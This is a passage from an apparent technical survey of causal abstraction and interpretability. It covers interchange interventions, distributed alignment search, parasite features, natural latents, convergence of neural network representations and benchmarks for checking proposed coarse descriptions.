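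Another reply is to change the fine variables. If the fine description divides the box into small cells and records the contents of each, every large region has its own fixed set of cells. The step from particles to cells still breaks the assumption. But τ-abstractions compose, so a modeller can justify that step separately and use constructive abstraction for the rest. The cells would normally have to record momentum and energy as well as density, because density alone isn't enough to predict how a fluid moves.

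For models on a fixed grid, changing the fine variables is the better solution. It doesn't help with coarse objects that move, such as a hurricane, which passes through different grid cells and contains different air from one day to the next. The fine variables that make up the hurricane depend on the state of the atmosphere, so a hurricane modeller has to use one of the weaker notions and state which interventions it covers.

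### Putting both levels in one model

The approaches above keep the fine and coarse models separate and connect them with a map. Combining both levels in a single causal graph would be convenient but is problematic because the fine variables determine the coarse ones. For example, if two tanks with contents x = (x₁, x₂) and total z each keep 90% of their water, and random rainfall adds r, the next total is z′ = 0.9z + r. Once we know z, also knowing x doesn't help us predict z′, and the reverse is true because x determines z.

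The graph x → z → z′ implies only the first of these independences, and z → x → z′ implies only the second. No causal graph of these three variables implies both, unless it also implies that z′ is independent of the tanks' contents. Intervening on the total can also make it inconsistent with the contents. If arrows run from the contents to the total, do(z = 10) removes those arrows and leaves the contents unchanged, so the model could have a total of ten litres when the tanks hold five and one.

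Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed factored space models to represent both levels together. The model starts from independent factors, here x₁, x₂ and r, and treats every variable at every level as a function of them. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The total and the detailed contents both have the history {x₁, x₂}, so neither comes before the other, and the model doesn't have to make one the cause of the other. The next total has the history {x₁, x₂, r}. The model leaves open whether the total or the detailed contents should count as the cause of later events, which is the issue in Kim's exclusion argument.

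Conditioning on a variable can shrink a history. Given z, z′ depends only on r, while x still depends on x₁ and x₂. These histories don't overlap, so x and z′ are independent given z. Given x, z is fully determined, so its history is empty and the other independence follows. If the second tank kept only 50%, the total would no longer be closed, so z′ would still depend on x₁ and x₂ given z, and the histories would overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables have disjoint histories exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent, and the result extends to conditional independence.

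Keeping two models and a map is simpler when each question concerns only one level. A factored space model is more useful when a question mixes levels, such as whether a regional average affects one particular location. However, the user has to find suitable independent factors, which may be hard for a real system. An intervention on the total amount of water is also still ambiguous until someone specifies how to divide the water between the tanks.

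## Relating a neural network's internals to an algorithm

A trained neural network is a structural causal model. Each neuron has an equation that determines its value from earlier neurons, and a program can read or overwrite any value during a run. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that brain scientists can only imagine having this much access to the brain. Even a complete record of the activations is only a fine description of the network, however. To explain what the network does, researchers propose a short algorithm as the coarse description and then try to find which of the network's values, if any, correspond to each step.

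### Swapping one step of a computation

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone proposes that it first computes p = x + y and then adds z. An interchange intervention tests this by running the computation on one input, the base, while taking the value of p from a run on another input, the source. With base 1, 2, 3 and source 4, 5, 6, the intervention replaces p = 3 with p = 9 in the algorithm, which then adds the base's z = 3 and outputs 12.

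To do the same to the network, a researcher runs it on the source and records the activations that supposedly hold p. The researcher then runs it on the base, overwrites those activations with the recorded ones and lets the network finish. An output of 12 matches the algorithm. An output of 6 means overwriting the activations had no effect, and an output of 15 means the recorded activations determined the whole output.

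However, this pair of inputs can't rule out other ways of grouping the sum. Each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so replacing any two base numbers with their source numbers adds 6 to the sum. A source of 4, 7, 5 distinguishes the three groupings.

| Algorithm | Value swapped | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y) + z | x + y | 12 | 14 |
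| x + (y + z) | y + z | 12 | 13 |
| (x + z) + y | x + z | 12 | 11 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap / all pairs tested.

IIA should be compared with a baseline. If the answer is yes or no and half of the swaps shouldn't change it, a network that ignores every swap will still score at least 50%. The swaps also use only activations that real inputs produce, so a high IIA is no evidence about more extreme interventions.

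### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose two neurons in the adding network hold

h₁ = 0.6p + 0.8z and h₂ = 0.8p − 0.6z,

and the output is 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂, which equals p + z. The base 1, 2, 3 gives activations of 4.2 and 0.6, and the source 4, 5, 6 gives 10.2 and 3.6. Swapping only the first neuron changes the output to 14.4, and swapping only the second changes it to 6.6. Neither is 12. But the combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals p. Swapping that combination while keeping 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ fixed gives activations of 7.8 and 5.4, and the output is 12.

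An alignment map is a function that re-expresses activations in this way. It must be invertible so that the researcher can convert the altered coordinates back into activations and let the network continue running. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds such a map by training.

The user first writes down an algorithm and picks one of its variables. They then choose a family of alignment maps, usually rotations, and a site, which in a language model means a layer, a position in the text and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy. The program samples pairs of inputs and uses the algorithm to calculate the correct output after each swap. It adjusts the map to make the network give that output as often as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. Finally, the user measures IIA on pairs not used in training, and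 repeats the search at other sites to see where the variable appears and disappears.

For rotations, the swap is

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where the columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors. In the example, R is the single column (0.6, 0.8). The source and base activations differ by (6, 3), and the component of this difference along R is 6. Adding 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activations gives 7.8 and 5.4, as before.

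### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around it. Or it might treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February.

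The researchers trained separate maps for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. In the three calendar and clock tasks, they could swap either the starting point or the number of steps with an IIA above 95% just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The IIA for the answer reached 100% after the same layer. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in layer 18 in all four tasks.

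Swapping activations between tasks showed what the model computes there. When the researchers moved activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". These swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each task, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. In the other direction, activations from a month question made the model complete an addition prompt with the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high (such as 114 instead of 14). The swaps distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to one of twelve months.

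This algorithm also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. For the questions it got wrong, swaps into addition still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. They fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching them off made the model more likely to pick a neighbouring answer. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead left it at 86%. These results strongly support the addition step because they don't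 depend only on a trained map. The study covers one model and doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

The choice of alignment map depends on what someone considers the natural unit of a network. If the unit is a neuron, no map is needed, and the task is to assign neurons to variables. If it is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, a rotation is the obvious choice. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched an algorithm for comparing pairs of objects, but a rotation revealed a match in the same network.

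Another option is to use learned features. For example, a sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers don't have to propose a variable before training it, but they still have to work out what each feature does.

Recent work has revived interest in neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues against the standard view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is weaker because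 a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs.

Even if each neuron has only one function, representing a variable may take many neurons. In Llama, for example, each group of neurons supplies only part of the sum. But neurons with a single function are easier to sort into separate groups, one for each variable, as constructive abstraction requires. A researcher could then rely less on a trained map, which, if flexible, can create a match between the network and the algorithm by itself.

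### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map gives an IIA of 100%. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
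- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because different inputs produce different activations, a map can in principle identify the input from the activations. It can then look up the correct answer for each swap and output activations that produce it. In that case the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

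Experiments showed that training can find such maps. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer of a small network, which seemed to show where the network had finished comparing the objects within each pair. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where this happened. Even a network with random weights reached over 80% IIA.

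The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia family on incomplete sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". Non-linear maps perfectly matched untrained models of every size to an algorithm for this task, including two sizes that fail the task even after training. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

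Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly, unrestricted maps match everything, and there is no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes. Their results suggest testing the map on sentences with names that were absent from training, since the non-linear map's IIA was low on such sentences. Held-out pairs that contain the same names as the training pairs are therefore a weak test.

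### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a second network adds x, y and z in one step and stores the total, t, in a neuron that the output copies. Another neuron stores p = x + y, but it has no effect on the output. Let the map use p and t − p as its coordinates. For the base input 1, 2, 3, both coordinates equal 3. Changing p to 9 while holding t − p at 3 changes t to 12, so the network outputs 12, as the algorithm (x + y) + z predicts. The IIA is 100% across all possible pairs of base and source inputs, although the network never uses p to compute its output.

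Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) study matches of this kind in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature joins a direction that separates the inputs (a discriminative direction) to one that changes the output (a steering direction), although the network doesn't connect the two. They imagine a model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, and add an inert neuron that records the subject's gender. A suitable map can then make gender appear to control whether the verb is "is" or "are".

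They prove that a linear map can do this whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and the map transfers differences along the discriminative direction to the steering direction, multiplied by λ. Suppose also that the two classes of input are at least 2d apart along the discriminative direction, with a spread of at most s within each class. Along the steering direction, assume that the output is fixed one way above c and the other way below −c, and that every activation is within m of zero and at least e from either threshold.

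A swap between classes then shifts the activations by at least 2dλ, which must exceed m + c to change the output from any starting point. A swap within a class shifts them by at most sλ, which must be less than e to leave the output alone. A suitable λ exists if

e/s > (m + c)/(2d).

For example, if d = 1, s = 0.2, m = 1.2, c = 0.5 and e = 0.3, any λ between 0.85 and 1.5 works. The researchers also prove a similar theorem for rotations, which need the classes to be further apart because they can't amplify differences.

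The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. One task used a deliberately absurd algorithm that gives female subjects plural verbs and male subjects singular ones. The score was the logarithm of the factor by which a swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form. The maps had strong effects in Pythia-1b, the main model tested. In Qwen2-1.5b, they scored 2.83 at the best layer, about a 17-fold change, compared with 2.03 (about 8-fold) for a rotation alone. In GPT2-Medium, the rotation alone scored slightly higher, at 2.53 against 2.46. A map for actual singular and plural agreement in Pythia-1b scored 4.3.

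The other task tested a plausible algorithm, carrying the one in two-digit addition. Since 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should give 81. The maps, unlike rotations, could make Llama-3.1-8B do this. But the maps could also make the same carry signal shift the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy in each case, even though no sensible algorithm for addition uses a carry to add 7.

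Removing the two dimensions identified with the map lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 ± 0.13%. Sutter and colleagues caution that models can compensate for missing parts and that Llama may still encode a carry non-linearly. Even so, the drop is far smaller than the 71 percentage points lost when the 28 addition neurons were removed. Feucht and colleagues describe addition with periodic components, which might not need a separate carry.

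Plotting the two dimensions provides another check. For genuine agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For both parasite features, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other.

### How defenders of causal abstraction reply

An earlier dispute concerned a narrower problem. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described swaps that combine a direction the output ignores with a "dormant" one, which is inactive on ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated. They called the result an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction the output ignores doesn't make a swap misleading, because genuine variables can lie partly along such directions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.)

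The first adding network, which stores p and z and then adds them, supports Wu and colleagues' reply. A swap that raises p by 6 is the same as raising both p and z by 3, which changes the output, and then moving 3 from z to p, which doesn't. Half of the swap therefore lies along a direction that doesn't affect the output, even though the network does use p.

The reply doesn't work for the second network. Because t = p + z, a linear map can turn either network's activations into the other's, so swaps at this layer alone can't distinguish them once all linear maps are allowed. Removing a variable can distinguish them. Setting p to zero while holding z fixed changes the first network's answer for 1, 2, 3 from 6 to 3, but setting the p neuron to zero in the second leaves the answer at 6. Sutter and colleagues add that parasite features don't need an ignored direction, since the network may use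 both directions for unrelated purposes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the 2025 theorem. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical objects implement any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. In their view, a complicated map still identifies real ways to control the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But to be a good explanation, the algorithm should also predict what the network will do in new cases.

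For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces using a general rule for "same" and "different" should also succeed with arrows. Likewise, a language model that checks whether a price lies between two limits should manage in Turkish lira as well as in dollars. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models handled such variations. They don't treat linearity as a universal rule, since they expect the right restrictions on maps to depend on the system and the task.

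Testing on new cases can expose lookup tables, which failed on new names, but the cases have to be chosen carefully. In another test of parasite features, a map let the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives absent from training, where swaps changed the odds 37-fold on average. Success on new words is therefore not enough. A better test is whether the algorithm predicts the network's ordinary behaviour, including its mistakes, as the addition algorithm did for calendar months. The topic algorithm fails this test because it predicts that Llama will ignore the adjectives.

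### Learning the algorithm instead of proposing it

DAS can only test an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. For a network that predicts how proteins fold, people may not know what to propose. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead try to learn the coarse model from the fine variables alone. They assume that the fine variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that a causal model of these factors is a valid abstraction of the fine model.

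To make the factors identifiable, the method assumes that each one has anchors, meaning at least one fine variable that influences only that factor and at least one that only that factor influences. Suppose neuron 1 affects neurons 4 and 5, neuron 3 affects 5 and 6, and neuron 2 affects 4, 5 and 6. Neuron 2 affects the same neurons as 1 and 3 combined, so two factors are enough, and neurons 1 and 3 reveal what each factor affects. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which neurons are anchors. It also allows one neuron to contribute to several factors, which constructive abstraction doesn't.

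On artificial data with 16 to 128 variables, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In the cases reported in detail, the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, but random mixtures of the true factors scored 0.64 to 0.70, which makes the result less impressive. When all the relationships were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for non-linear links remained at 0.70 or higher.

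Saulus and colleagues also applied the method to small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The natural intermediate steps for this task are divisibility by 2 and by 3. It is unknown whether the method can work on a large language model or whether such a model satisfies the anchor assumption.

Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that this has proven difficult, and that the team will focus on safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a text is also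 a coarse description of the network, so researchers can test it in a similar way, by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the text implies.

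## Translating concepts between models with different variables

Two people can model the same data separately and end up with different latent variables, even if their models make identical predictions. If neither model is a coarse-graining of the other, no map C connects them, and a variable in one may correspond to nothing in the other.

The reason for this doubt, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised, is that theories with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same testable predictions. For example, suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90% of days. Alice's model has a latent variable for rain in the north, which the southern report matches 90% of the time. Bob's model has a latent variable for rain in the south, which the northern report matches 90% of the time. A third model has a regional weather variable that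 each station independently reports correctly 94.7% of the time. All three models give the same probability to every pair of reports, so we can't use the reports to choose between them. But Alice's variable doesn't determine Bob's, because they differ on one day in ten.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (*Natural Latents*, 2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. They assume that Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each model's latent variable fully explains the connection between the observations. Their answer depends on two conditions.

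- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable. For instance, the rolls of a die are independent once we know its bias.
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone determines the latent variable, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For instance, any small patch in a photograph of a bike may be enough to tell its colour.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The first theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. Suppose Λ′ is either 0 or 1, and that for some value of Λ it is 1 with probability q. Λ′ can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two results are too, and they differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Since they always match, this probability must be zero, so q is 0 or 1 and Λ determines Λ′. The same reasoning works for variables with more values.

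Translation is guaranteed if Alice's variable is a natural latent. Her variable is then redundant, and Bob's mediates by assumption, so Bob's variable determines hers.

Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is fixed. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. The theorem has to assume that Alice's variable mediates, because a constant is a function of any variable but doesn't account for the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

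### Temperature and coin flips

For a gas at equilibrium, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separated pieces, each containing a very large number of molecules. Either piece gives almost the same precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Temperature also approximately mediates between the pieces, because chaotic motion destroys their other correlations. Once we know the temperature, the details of one piece provide almost no information about the other. Bob might describe the gas by its average kinetic energy or by a long list of other facts, but if his description accounts for the correlation between the pieces, it also gives the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell argue this intuitively and don't calculate the error.

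Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is heads if most flips were heads and tails if most were tails. She then repeats this with a second batch. Before any flips, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias exactly mediates between them. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second nearly always has the same median. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

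When the conditions hold only approximately, the mediator leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors. For the coin, this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since only one of the redundancy errors is above zero, adding them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so there is serious doubt about the median only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That has a 6% chance, and the doubt is then about one bit.

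Adding the errors separately gives 0.47 bits for the weather stations, which is exactly the uncertainty left about Alice's variable when we know Bob's.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Even if Carol knows that most flips were heads, learning that the first batch had 900 heads would still lead her to expect about 900 in the second. The bias is a better candidate, since it mediates exactly and both batches give similar estimates of it.

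### How far the guarantee reaches

The two models have to divide the observations in the same way, and the division affects which variables are approximately redundant. A single coin flip gives little information about the coin's bias, so the bias is approximately redundant across large batches of flips but not across individual flips. Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bound grows with the number of parts, and suggest grouping many observations into a few large parts.

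Exact natural latents are rare because f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) must hold without exception, which makes some combinations of observations impossible. If the weather stations disagreed even once in a million days, they would have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore rely on the approximate theorem, which allows small errors in both conditions.

Many useful concepts may not qualify even approximately. For example, if two tests each detect a disease in only 80% of patients who have it, neither result is enough to determine whether a patient is ill, so illness isn't redundant across the tests. A commenter on *Natural Latents* raised a similar concern about things people care about that ordinary sensors don't reveal. Wentworth and Lorell reply that different concepts can be natural over different parts of the world, and that people who want to communicate can look for those parts. For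 instance, two tissue samples might each be enough to diagnose the disease. A concept that fails the conditions may still be translatable, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every variable Bob might use.

The assumption of identical predictions is a more serious problem in practice because separately trained models never agree perfectly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes how the guarantee can fail when one model's predictions include a tiny share of a different distribution. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell reply that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that short programs can compute, tolerates approximate agreement.

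A similar difficulty arises with neural networks. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) discusses models that score each possible output by combining a representation of the input with one of the output, as language models do. If two such models give identical probabilities and their outputs are diverse enough, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have dissimilar representations.

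The 2026 paper therefore compares logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Comparing logits can reveal differences that barely affect the usual comparison of probabilities. If one model gives an output a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, this output adds only about 0.00001 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the log-probabilities differ by almost 14.

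### Whether trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to find natural latents, because a natural latent is both the smallest variable that explains the connection between observations and the largest variable that each observation determines on its own. They cite similarities between trained networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice, but one of them warns against applying the theorems directly to language models.

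*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks had representations more similar to one another. To compare vision models with language models, the researchers used pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. For each pair, they found the 10 images closest to its image in the vision model and the 10 captions closest to its caption in the language model, then measured the fraction of pairs that the two lists shared. The overlap was higher for better language models but reached only 0.16 out of 1. The paper leaves open whether this is strong alignment.

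The mathematical argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* assumes that each kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with underlying events, which isn't true of captions that leave out details. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can appear more similar merely because of their size. Representations with more dimensions have a higher similarity by chance under some measures, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairs and recalculated the best score to find a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

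(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all items at once. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced CKA's correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

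Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA. The layers with the highest chance similarity tend to set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that match best. For example, suppose a small model scores 0.3 with a threshold of 0.1, and a large one scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4. After calibration, the small model scores 0.22 and the large one 0.17, so the order reverses. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the trend in CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

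In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for global agreement that doesn't depend on distances matching. They connected all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length. More capable models shared more links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. This is weaker evidence of global convergence than it seems, because every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the models shared.

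### Shared categories and different details

A test with only about a thousand items can make models seem to agree because there are few close neighbours to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the overlap stayed stable.

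Some of the fall is expected, because the 10 nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger collection, which makes the test more demanding. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the change in scale can't explain the whole difference between vision and language models.

Koepke and colleagues found that the two kinds of model largely agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. One possible explanation comes from natural latents. A photograph and its caption may both show that the subject is a car, but only the photograph shows its exact pose, so only the category is redundant. However, missing information doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, and agreement remained well below the level found between models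 of the same kind.

The trend in ability also looks less certain with newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on reasoning benchmarks, but partly continued it on the language benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used.

Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless it is compared with the score for untrained models. The paper also finds that the convergence is concentrated in the layers that process the input.

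*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. The evidence is strong that models converge on broad categories, but much weaker that they converge on a single complete representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues against treating similarity between models as evidence of one underlying reality, because models could share a misleading correlation.

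Low similarity doesn't rule out translation either. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, two common training objectives lead models to learn the same relations with different distances. If D is the squared distance between two items in one model, the other model's is

2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))),

where t is a constant. With t = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 become about 0.79 and 1.73. The order of the distances stays the same, so the models agree on every item's nearest neighbours, but their CKA is below 1. Anyone who knows the formula can convert one model's distances into the other's exactly.

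## Testing a proposed relation between levels

Neuroscientists can rarely check an explanation of a brain area against a known correct answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors while it started up three video games.

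The correct coarse description is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. None of the methods recovered this description. Removing one transistor at a time showed that 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 1,565 were not needed for any. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games, but each belongs to a general-purpose circuit such as an adder, so none is specialized for a particular game. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Reducing all the activity to six signals revealed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but not what it computes.

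Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting up three games uses only part of what the chip can do, and that isolating a single operation might have revealed more. Most of these findings were still accurate measurements, but they fell short because finding structure in the data doesn't test a stated account of how the chip works.

### A benchmark with known answers

Méloux and colleagues asked which measures can tell a correct account from an incorrect one. They built ten simulated systems for which they already knew a valid coarse description:

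- a gas of 128 particles, described by the gas laws
- two models of spreading heat, described by the heat equation
- individual predators and prey, described by equations for the two populations
- a magnet, described by the Ising model
- a gene network from a fly embryo, described by a yes-or-no rule
- two electronic circuits, described by logical operations
- a transformer compiled from a short ranking program, so that its algorithm is known
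- the MOS 6502, described by transistors, logic gates or instructions.

They then deliberately broke each relation. For example, they doubled the coupling in the coarse model of the magnet, matched a gene's signal to the wrong cells, and fixed one bit of the chip's main register at zero. They wanted a measure to give a correct description an error of at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a broken one an error of at least 0.15. They tested more than thirty measures from four families.

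| Family | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Outputs on ordinary inputs | Different mechanisms can give the same outputs |
| Functional | How outputs respond to changed inputs | It ignores the steps in between |
| Information-theoretic and representational | What information the system contains | The system may not use that information |
| Causal | Effects of interventions | Some versions check only the outputs or ignore omitted variables |

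Only causal measures were reliable. Many others didn't apply to most of the systems, and some, including one that compared Sobol indices, assigned high errors even to correct descriptions. Sobol indices measure how much of an output's variation comes from each input. Méloux and colleagues caution that they computed these indices from too few samples to judge the method fairly.

They also designed six small failures that are invisible in ordinary data or appear only under particular interventions. These failures favor causal measures, so it is more informative to compare causal measures with each other. The table compares interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with causal abstraction error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues propose.

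| What is wrong with the account | IIA | CAE, omitted variables left alone | CAE, omitted variables disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It gets an intermediate value wrong, then compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It adds a false causal link | Caught | Caught | Caught |
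| It is wrong about a value that never occurs naturally | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It leaves out a real causal link | Missed | Caught | Caught |

IIA can miss the compensating error. The true system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the mistaken account has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. If we swap in the value of m from a run with x = 4, m is 8 in the true system and 12 in the account, but both give z = 11. IIA compares only the outputs, so it does not detect the error. Setting m to 6 in both reveals it, because z is then 9 in the true system and 7 in the account.

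The last two rows are harder to explain. In principle, swapping an intermediate value should reveal a missing link from that value to the output, and swaps between ordinary runs should produce only values that occur naturally. The reported results are the opposite in both cases, so they may depend on how the researchers implemented IIA.

### Causal abstraction error

CAE is a sampled version of the average error used for approximate abstraction, with an added test of omitted variables. For example, we can use it to test whether the total water in the two leaking tanks from earlier, which keep 90% and 50% of their water, follows z' = 0.7z.

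1. Choose at random which coarse variables to set and what values to give them. For example, set the total to 10 litres.
2. Choose at random a fine state that has those coarse values, such as nine litres in the first tank and one in the second.
3. In some trials, also give random values to the fine variables that the account calls irrelevant.
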